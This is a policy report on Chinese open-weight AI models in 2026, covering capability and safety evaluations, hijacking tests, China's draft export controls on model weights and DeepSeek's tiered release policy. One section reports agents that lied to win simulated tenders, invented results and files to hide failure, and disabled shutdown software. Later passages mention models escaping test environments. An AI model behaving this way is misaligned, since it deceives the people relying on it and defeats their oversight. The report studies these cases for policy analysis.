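The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The model scored 98 per cent on a public mathematics test, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8, but 42 per cent on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, on which Opus 4.8 scored 61. A model's training data may include questions from public tests, and a test can't distinguish between strong models if they all score above 95 per cent.

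Hosting can distort the results in the other direction. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that a poor setup there can make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup.

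It is harder to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that it had narrowed for cyberattacks. CAISI found that the overall lag was growing, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady, according to The Decoder. These results cover different skills and periods, so they may all be right. The lag also doesn't depend on a single Chinese company. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time. DeepSeek then took first place with V4-Pro, and by June 2026 Z.ai probably had the strongest open-weight model anywhere.

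A lag in months can also make a gap seem smaller than it is. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a frontier model can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, an open model 5.7 months behind can handle tasks only about half as long as the best closed model can. Measuring the lag from release dates adds another error, because developers use their models before they announce them. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before the public heard of it.

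### Safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so refusal tests of a downloadable model show the best case, in which no one has tampered with it.

In September 2025, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider.

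GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a plainly criminal purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which do not mention a criminal purpose. A security engineer might make the same requests for good reasons, so a model that refuses only when a request states a criminal purpose will also help attackers who don't mention theirs.

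K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either. UK AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, but too rarely to hinder the testing.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models that CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the result does not show that GLM-5.2 is a dangerous biology assistant. A confident wrong answer would count against the safeguards even though it might hinder an attacker.

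CAISI also tested for hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while doing a task for its user. Weak defences against hijacking endanger the user rather than a third party. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones.

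The comparison with American models is not entirely fair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters running, as customers get them, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters that Z.ai may use in its service. This is a fair test of the downloadable model, which comes without the company's protection, but it can't show that Z.ai protects its paying customers worse than Anthropic does.

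#### Deception and resistance to control

A model can misbehave without being asked to, and refusals don't prevent this. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes agents based on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models that lied about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, and lied again when told to try once more. Another agent hid its failure by inventing results and files. In an October 2026 test, a DeepSeek model disabled software meant to shut it down.

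Most of the cases Reuters found came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to provoke failures. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped onto the internet or evaded shutdown outside a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies such behaviour, told Reuters that American laboratories see the same warning signs. He did not consider the Chinese cases particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but expected agents to misbehave more competently as they improve.

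Closed American models also show this behaviour, so publishing the weights did not cause it. Publishing them does make the behaviour easier for outsiders to study.

### Published safety results

Outsiders have done much of this testing because Chinese developers publish few safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Only 31 of the releases, or 3.6 per cent, had a published safety result for that particular model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. For nine of the 31, the result was available by launch, which matters because a report published after a model's weights are public can only warn people.

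According to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, the researchers arrived at that figure by collecting 741 models intended for products and 116 research models, then searching their model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. A result counted only if it included a number or a substantive finding, for example on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. DeepSeek, for instance, says that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a reader can't check such a statement against a particular release.

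The 3.6 per cent figure is low partly because of how SemiAnalysis counted. If a company published one safety report for a model that came in eight sizes, the researchers credited only the version the report covered. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently. The figure reflects what outsiders can verify, and SemiAnalysis says that a missing result does not prove that a company skipped the test.

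SemiAnalysis also found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This gap is more serious than missing reports for dozens of small or old models, because the Western case for withholding weights is about these dangers.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, so their record is probably better, but SemiAnalysis's count doesn't establish by how much. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave failing grades to companies from the United States, China and Europe in its Summer 2026 index. Poor safety practice is evidently not limited to China, though the practices of companies with failing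 grades can still differ a good deal.

### The interests of the evaluators

Several of these evaluators have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the same department that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and it tests the products of America's main rival. The Decoder says CAISI likely has its own political agenda. UK AISI is part of an American ally's government, and some of the private firms that report on Chinese models are American.

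Politicians in Washington have made claims that go beyond the test results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models in November. In it, the chairmen compare the models with the cheap Huawei equipment that American phone companies bought and later had to remove at public expense. The report calls open-weight distribution a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It also finds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This could be true, but if it is, test results can't settle the matter either way. Outsiders also can't check part of the committee's evidence, which is in a classified annex.

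CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include the model's good performance against hijacking and its improvement over earlier Chinese models, which suggests the results aren't propaganda. CAISI and UK AISI separately found its cyber ability comparable to that of the same American model, though the two institutes work together and may share assumptions. CAISI describes its methods in detail, and anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and repeat the tests that use public questions. Outsiders can't repeat CAISI's private tests of hijacking and safeguards in the same way, so the results on safeguards deserve more caution than those on cyber ability.

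Political bias could also skew evaluations in either direction. An official who wants to defend American export controls would want Chinese models to appear to be falling behind, while one who wants to ban the models would want them to look powerful. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trails the frontier but has probably overtaken every other open-weight model, which is not ideal for either purpose.

### Attackers, defenders and marginal risk

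The tests were all artificial to some degree, but CrowdStrike, an American security company, has reported real attackers using DeepSeek in 14 countries. This is evidence that criminals or spies find the model useful. It is much weaker evidence about marginal risk, because the number of countries does not show what attackers could have done without the model. They might have used an American model, an older open one or ordinary hacking tools. Attackers can also use DeepSeek through its developer's own service, in which case publishing the weights made no difference.

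Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for defence after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The case is most impressive if closed models had refused to help. That is plausible, because an investigator has to ask a model to explain attack code, and a filter may not be able to distinguish that request from an attacker's.

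If so, safeguards meant to protect the public hindered a victim, and an open-weight model solved the problem. A company that has the weights can also investigate a break-in without sending its logs and passwords to an outside service. But Hugging Face has experts who can run a model at short notice, which a small hospital might not be able to do. The developer of a closed model could also solve much of the problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified investigators, as OpenAI's trusted-access scheme is meant to do.

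The attack itself involved closed models run by their own developer, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent serious incidents, even if it lets the developer shut its agents down afterwards. One break-in and one investigation are too few to show whether open models help attackers or defenders more, and successful attacks and defenses may never become public.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' test of marginal risk, K3 added very little for someone with full access to the best American models, because those models are better at every cyber task in the joint assessment. K3 added more for an attacker whom the American companies would block. The fair comparison in that case is between K3 and whatever help the attacker could get from American models despite their filters. The capability scores do not measure this because the institutes had switched those filters off.

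Price also matters to such an attacker. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about 85 dollars with either of the two Claude Opus models it compared, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Repeated attempts help little if a model always gets stuck at the same step, so K3's single complete success matters more than a low price alone.

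None of this measures how many additional attacks succeed because the weights are public. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar attackers with and without the model, or investigate enough real break-ins to learn which tools the attackers had and which they could have used instead. CrowdStrike's count and the Hugging Face case provide neither kind of evidence. Results on cyberattacks also can't be applied to biology, where the evidence on Chinese models mostly shows whether they answer questions.

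Comparing K3 with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, comes closest to measuring the added risk directly. K3 got six steps further into the simulated network on average and scored eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. That is a moderate increase in risk over the latest public model. But GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier, and a few more increases of that size would bring a freely downloadable model close to the July level of the best closed models.

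## Chinese government rules on releasing and exporting model weights

Before October 2026, Chinese law regulated AI services inside China in some detail but did little to regulate the publication of model weights abroad. That month, two ministries proposed requiring export licences for the largest models and banning the export of certain cyberattack tools.

### The law before October 2026

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to that public, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国*, a guide for foreign companies by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Providers of independent AI services file with the cyberspace authorities, while providers of apps that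 call a model already on file complete a simpler registration.

Moonshot must therefore follow these rules when it opens its chatbot to users in China. The Measures do not require it to get permission before publishing weights for developers abroad. If another company in China builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company must comply as the service provider. The state could control what Chinese users see without controlling which weights developers release.

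Beijing could also control weights through export law. Since 2001, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology have kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But additions in recent years were mostly methods for processing and manufacturing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of the October proposal (2026).

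Officials could also intervene in individual cases. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds, and the companies had to undo it.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has drafted rules on open release and publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. The Framework is guidance, so a developer does not need the committee's approval to publish weights. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

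### Announcement 48

The two ministries published their proposal as Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026 and invited comments until 15 November. The text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The technical limits are in an annex, which the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal describes in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) and the American law firm Akin describes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

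The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17. The bans include AI that generates malicious code, adapts it and helps it escape detection, if the technology meets certain technical limits and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also include high-performance agents for such systems, and large models that companies trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, and then offered as services. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal attribute this milder treatment to defenders also using such tools.

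It is unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model. K3 can write working attacks on some software, but Moonshot did not build it as a hacking tool. The law firm thinks a system's main purpose may affect how officials classify it. The easier licences described below cover only restricted technologies, so if officials decided that a strong general model fell under the ban, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights abroad. A cautious company could avoid the question by weakening a model's hacking abilities before release, as several Chinese developers did that autumn.

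One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports they have begun but not completed. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad,
- authorises its use abroad, for instance by licensing intellectual property,
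- passes into foreign ownership or control, or
- does something else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The company must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and infers that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The third condition would also apply to a sale like that of Manus.

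Uploading new weights to a public site arguably counts as authorising use abroad, because even a free licence lets foreigners use the technology. But most of the required details make little sense for an open release. For example, a developer cannot name everyone who will download a public file. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases and for code that companies in the same group share with each other. According to MOFCOM's questions and answers, which the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) reprinted in full, exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register.

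### The thresholds

The proposed licence for large models would cover more than weights. It would also cover important checkpoints (versions of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for training it or running it faster. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it.
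- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

President Biden used the first number in a 2023 executive order on AI safety, and California uses it in its AI safety law, SB 53. MOFCOM says it consulted international practice.

The top-ten condition is much less precise. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking can come from mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms, in China or abroad, and can cover overall performance, special skills, global usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The note does not specify whose ranking counts. A model well below 2 trillion parameters could therefore need a licence because it is popular. Chinese models have led weekly usage on OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, for 29 consecutive weeks, according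 to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Several are probably in its top ten. The rank that counts is the one at the time of export, so a developer might not know months ahead whether it will need a licence.

#### Whether "important data" is a further condition

News reports differ on who needs a licence. According to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the restriction covers models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data, a class below core data, broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this reading, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by keeping such data out of training, however large its model.

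According to the law firms' accounts of the annex, training on important data and exceeding a threshold are separate grounds for control, and either is enough. The clearest evidence is an exception, described by Jincheng Tongda & Neal, to the control on models trained on important data. It applies if the important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, did not substantially improve core research ability in the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's answers, and if the developer takes security measures. A separate exception covers important data that the public can legally obtain. Neither exception releases a model from the other controls on large models, so a developer that used no important data would still need a licence for a sufficiently large model. Akin and ChinaTalk also treat the thresholds as independent of the data.

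#### Kimi K3 as an example

On the compute condition alone, no published Chinese model would need a licence. Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a fifth of the threshold.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent over the size limit. Epoch AI counted three other Chinese models above 2 trillion: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

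A model can be this large and still need relatively little computing because of a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of weights used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. One of the Qwen models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which by Alibaba's naming convention means 2.4 trillion weights with about 95 billion in use at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this kind, the calculation would be:

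6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

If the same model used all its weights for every token, the result would be about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, five times the threshold. The size condition therefore covers Chinese models that the compute condition does not. It is also easier to evade, because a developer could keep a model just under 2 trillion weights. Few seem likely to do so for long, since DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion.

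Exceeding the threshold would not affect people who use K3, because Announcement 48 excludes technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. But if the draft became law unchanged, Moonshot would probably need a licence to sell its undisclosed training methods to a foreign firm.

### Publishing weights and selling them

The exclusion does not cover unpublished models. For a first release, MOFCOM promises an automatic licence, which it says will in most cases amount to clearance on filing. Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation also covers other ways of supplying a restricted model to foreigners.

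| What the Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, website or API | No licence |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | No licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |
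| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

The draft is therefore stricter about giving weights to one foreign bank than about releasing them publicly. For preventing misuse, this is backwards, because the bank can be identified and is bound by a contract, unlike an anonymous downloader. It makes more sense if Beijing wants Chinese open models to spread while monitoring private transfers of technology.

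"Automatic" may also mean less than it seems to. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the expedited process would mean in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports his warning that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. For example, a launch partner that wants the weights a week before the public might need an ordinary licence. Even a quick filing requirement gives officials a chance to refuse.

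### Whether the rules are final

The consultation closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft two days later, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by late November. The ministries can therefore still change the proposed bans, licences and automatic licences, but registration remains compulsory.

By 21 November, Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an early test of how officials treat large open releases. People's Daily calls it the largest open-source model in the world, which would make it at least as large as K3 and well above the proposed size limit. The article does not mention whether Moonshot registered the release, but the Communist Party's newspaper would probably not have praised the model if officials had wanted to stop it. The article also presents open models as a way for developing countries to get advanced abilities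 at low cost, so the newspaper is still making the fairness argument after the draft.

### Three explanations for the draft

#### Protecting intellectual property

China has long used the catalogue to protect industries in which it is ahead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them. The October draft lists AI alongside solar cells and gene therapy, which have little in common with it except commercial value. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts on preventing an outflow of core technologies.

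The thresholds for large models also support this explanation. A model can qualify because it is popular or cheap to train, neither of which makes it dangerous. MOFCOM has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This would make sense for protecting trade secrets, but it would also fit a concern with marginal risk, since an outdated model adds little to what attackers already have.

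The main evidence against this explanation is the automatic licence. A government determined to keep Chinese methods at home would not automatically approve the publication of weights and architectures. It might do so, however, if it placed more value on the private parts that the ordinary licence protects, such as training code and data preparation.

#### Preventing misuse

MOFCOM explains the controls mostly as a way to prevent misuse. It said malicious-code technology could harm both China's national security and "common security" if non-state actors obtained it, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The outright ban on such technology and the proposed ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous are good evidence that the ministry means this, since neither serves a company's usual interest in selling what it makes.

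But the officials' idea of security is broader than public safety. The draft would also require licences for some voice-recognition technology and for software that translates Chinese and minority languages above a certain standard. ChinaTalk groups these with the controls that mainly protect the state. Export controls also don't stop criminals in China from using Chinese models.

Concern about misuse explains the licence for large models less well than it explains the ban. Anyone abroad could keep using a restricted model through an API without a licence. This exemption can be consistent with a concern about misuse because the developer keeps control of a hosted model. The automatic licence for open weights is consistent with that concern only if officials intend to refuse it when a model looks dangerous. MOFCOM has not published a safety test that a model would have to pass.

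#### Bargaining power with Washington

ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a set of dependencies that Beijing can use against other countries, and the addition of algorithms during the TikTok dispute is a precedent. Beijing also imposes and suspends other controls on exports to the United States. On 24 November it extended a suspension of its controls on gallium, germanium and other materials until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Because the extension is short, Beijing can still use the threat of reimposing the controls. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told Bloomberg that the October draft signals that China won't stand still just because relations with the West are steadier.

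MOFCOM denies that the measures target any country, but it is willing to treat countries differently, since it promises extra help with exports for joint capacity-building among members of WAICO, the new AI organisation in Shanghai. On 16 November the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computing power in other countries, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The rule gives Beijing a new reason to want bargaining power, but it came a month after the Chinese draft, so it can't explain the draft's timing.

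Threatening to withhold model weights would also give China little leverage at the moment. An American company that has downloaded K3 can keep using it indefinitely, whereas a factory that uses gallium needs a continuing supply, and American developers have stronger models of their own. The threat would be more effective if foreign companies came to rely on regular updates from China.

Concern about misuse best explains the draft's ban on attack tools, while protecting intellectual property explains its thresholds and strict treatment of private transfers. Bargaining is the weakest of the three explanations, resting on Beijing's past behaviour and the discretion the draft would give officials. It could become truer later, since officials can use a licence for purposes its drafters did not intend.

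### Webster's forecast

Two months before the draft, Webster asked why the Chinese government had not restricted open weights and what might lead it to do so. He expected officials to act only if they saw security risks that outweighed the economic and reputational benefits of openness and that they could not reduce in other ways. He considered four possible reasons for them to act.

The first was that dissidents might use open models against the Communist Party. Webster thought this an unlikely trigger, because reaching large numbers of people in China means passing through identity checks and surveillance. The October draft gives no reason to disagree with him. Its entries on sensitive data and minority languages concern state security, but not dissidents running a model at home.

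He took cyberattacks on China more seriously. A model as capable as Mythos Preview could help criminals or hostile states attack Chinese systems, and China's reputation would suffer if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe. He compared the possible recriminations to those over Covid. But he doubted that officials would react to capability alone, because an attacker also needs expertise, computing power and a motive. The draft supports his emphasis on cyber risk. Its strictest rule on AI misuse concerns malicious code, and MOFCOM justified that rule partly by the danger to sensitive systems. The draft defines the technology covered by the rule by both its possible targets and the model's performance.

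Webster's third possible trigger was a demonstration that AI could help someone create a new pathogen, but this has not been the trigger so far. The draft's ban on techniques for making pathogens more dangerous is in its biomedical section, and Akin's list of AI controls includes nothing specific to biology. Webster also thought Beijing might respond to a biological threat with milder measures, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data.

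Finally, he thought that being behind gave Beijing time to see whether American models ran into serious trouble and, if they did, to block a Chinese release. Events in 2026 partly followed this order. OpenAI and Anthropic reported over the summer that their models had evaded controls and attacked outside websites, and the Chinese draft appeared in October. However, MOFCOM did not cite those incidents, and a rule that covers 40 technologies probably took longer than a few weeks to prepare. K3, a Chinese model, had also broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

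Webster was therefore largely right about which danger would prompt officials to act, and that they would not necessarily prohibit open releases. His account leaves out the protection of valuable technology, because he was asking about risks from release, but that motive matters for predicting future policy. If officials care mainly about misuse, their concern should depend on how good a model is at hacking rather than on its size. If they care mainly about China's technological lead, they may start refusing licences when Chinese models catch up with American ones, even if the models are harmless.

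The draft also brings China closer to localizing the Western norm than Xi's speech or the other statements of July did. It specifies which models need a ministry's permission, partly with a threshold borrowed from American safety rules. But it controls whether technology leaves China, and would not require a developer to show that publication is safe. A refusal to license the open release of a dangerous model would be much stronger evidence, but no such refusal has become public.

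## Safety conditions that Chinese developers set on their own releases

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek committed to publishing the weights of its strongest models only after showing that doing so is safe. The ministries' October draft has no such condition. Chinese developers' earlier safety commitments were much more general.

### The 2024 pledge and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), they promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), be open about what their frontier models can and can't do, and set up internal bodies responsible for security. The wording was close to that of the Seoul commitments, which Z.ai was the only Chinese firm to have signed.

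As Singer describes them, none of these promises sets a condition for publishing weights, so a company could test a model, report worrying results and still publish the weights.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, went further in 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which mark specific threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and so serve as early warnings. Developers can release a model normally if it stays below the yellow lines. If it crosses a yellow line, they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or deployment.

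An analyst draws these lines by considering where the model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal gang might run the model on a private server without filters and use its ability to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A model could be acceptable as a monitored service but not as a download, because publication changes where it will run.

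In practice, the yellow lines restrict open releases more than the red lines do. Nobody can control how a model is deployed once anyone can download it, so a developer that followed the framework strictly would struggle to publish anything above a yellow line. In the laboratory's first tests, in 2025, some existing models were already above a yellow line, though none had crossed a red one. But the framework is only advisory, and it did not restrict a company's releases until the company adopted it.

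### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on its website's transparency page. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that the file was gone by the next day, although other people had saved copies. DeepSeek may be revising the text, or it may have reconsidered the policy. It is safer to treat the policy as a statement of DeepSeek's intentions in early December than as a settled rule.

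In the saved text, DeepSeek keeps its commitment to open weights and does not regard openness as a risk in itself. Its reasons are faster research, outside scrutiny, privacy and independence from a single provider. It also accepts the main technical point of the Western case, that a developer loses most of its control over a model once the weights are public.

DeepSeek assesses downloads and online services separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approving a model for the website or API does not authorise publishing its weights. Customers might use a model on DeepSeek's servers for months before they can download it, or might never be able to download it.

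Any model that DeepSeek wants to publish must go through tests without the online service's safeguards, in four areas:

- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway very influential decision-makers.
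- **Loss of control:** whether its goals could drift and it could escape human control.

DeepSeek's evaluations cover what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for an online service, but it offers less reassurance about a downloadable model, because someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to change its inclinations.

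For the same reason, testing a model without the service's filters may not be enough. The model could do well on the tests only because it refuses harmful requests, unless DeepSeek also retrains it to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A new AI ethics committee supervises the policy and must approve any release of weights in the two higher tiers. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

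DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose model, according to Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Few Chinese releases have come with safety results, so cards that include them would be a clear improvement on the industry's record.

### How the tiers work

DeepSeek places each unreleased model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. Let *s* be the model's score in a risk area, *o* the score of the strongest open-weight model, and *f* the score of the frontier models available only through controlled channels.

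- **L1** (*s* < *o*): DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2** (*o* ≤ *s* < *f*): DeepSeek must also compare the remaining risk with its red lines, reduce the risk and get the committee's approval. It must consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.
- **L3** (*s* ≥ *f*): DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless its analysis shows, in an internal record, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

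TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model is classified separately in each area. A model that trails on general tests can still be L3 for biology, and its weights would then have to meet the L3 condition.

DeepSeek takes its red lines from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which sets five across the four areas. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (*И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*), DeepSeek concedes that these red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The key decision for an L3 model is therefore whether the margin is large enough, even though nobody can measure it precisely.

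A model's tier depends on its competitors. In a hypothetical case, Model A scores 50 on cyberattacks, and DeepSeek later trains Model B, which scores 65.

| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A is ready | 40 | 60 | 50 | L2 |
| A rival publishes a model that scores 55 | 55 | 60 | 50 | L1 |
| Model B is ready | 55 | 60 | 65 | L3 |
| An American company launches a closed model that scores 80 | 55 | 80 | 65 | L2 |

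Both of DeepSeek's models moved down a tier, although neither model changed. Model A no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. Model B still needs both, but it no longer needs a documented margin to be published.

#### Whether a fixed limit stops the loosening

Only the policy's red lines could serve as a fixed limit, because they describe harms rather than a model's place in a ranking. However, DeepSeek has to check models against them only at L2 and above. If the rival's model in the example had crossed a red line, Model A might have too, and the L1 procedure would not require anyone to check.

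L1 models must still pass the ordinary safety assessment, and DeepSeek says it will not proceed with any release whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. Either safeguard could stop a dangerous L1 model if the assessors were strict. But neither specifies a capability level that DeepSeek will not exceed, so the protection depends on the company's judgement at the time.

A model's tier can change within a day. Judged only by July's ExploitBench scores, a hypothetical DeepSeek model that scored 28 per cent would have fallen between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It would have been L2 on 26 July and L1 the next day, when Moonshot published K3's weights.

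This makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because a careful review of a model weaker than K3 would take time that DeepSeek could use to review more dangerous ones. An L1 model also can never raise the highest score among open models, so DeepSeek itself cannot raise that score without a red-line analysis.

DeepSeek's rivals can raise the threshold in its rule by releasing stronger open models, so the rule then follows the least cautious of them. Scores also don't account for cost, and a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek's V4-Pro can add to the risk even if it is weaker than the best open model.

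### Comparison with the American frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also kept the option of responding to competitors. The table uses the versions of their frameworks in force in spring 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company | What triggers stricter conditions | How the conditions can loosen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Matching the best open or closed models in a risk area | Automatically, when other companies release stronger models |
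| OpenAI | Reaching a defined capability level, High or Critical | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, but must say so publicly |
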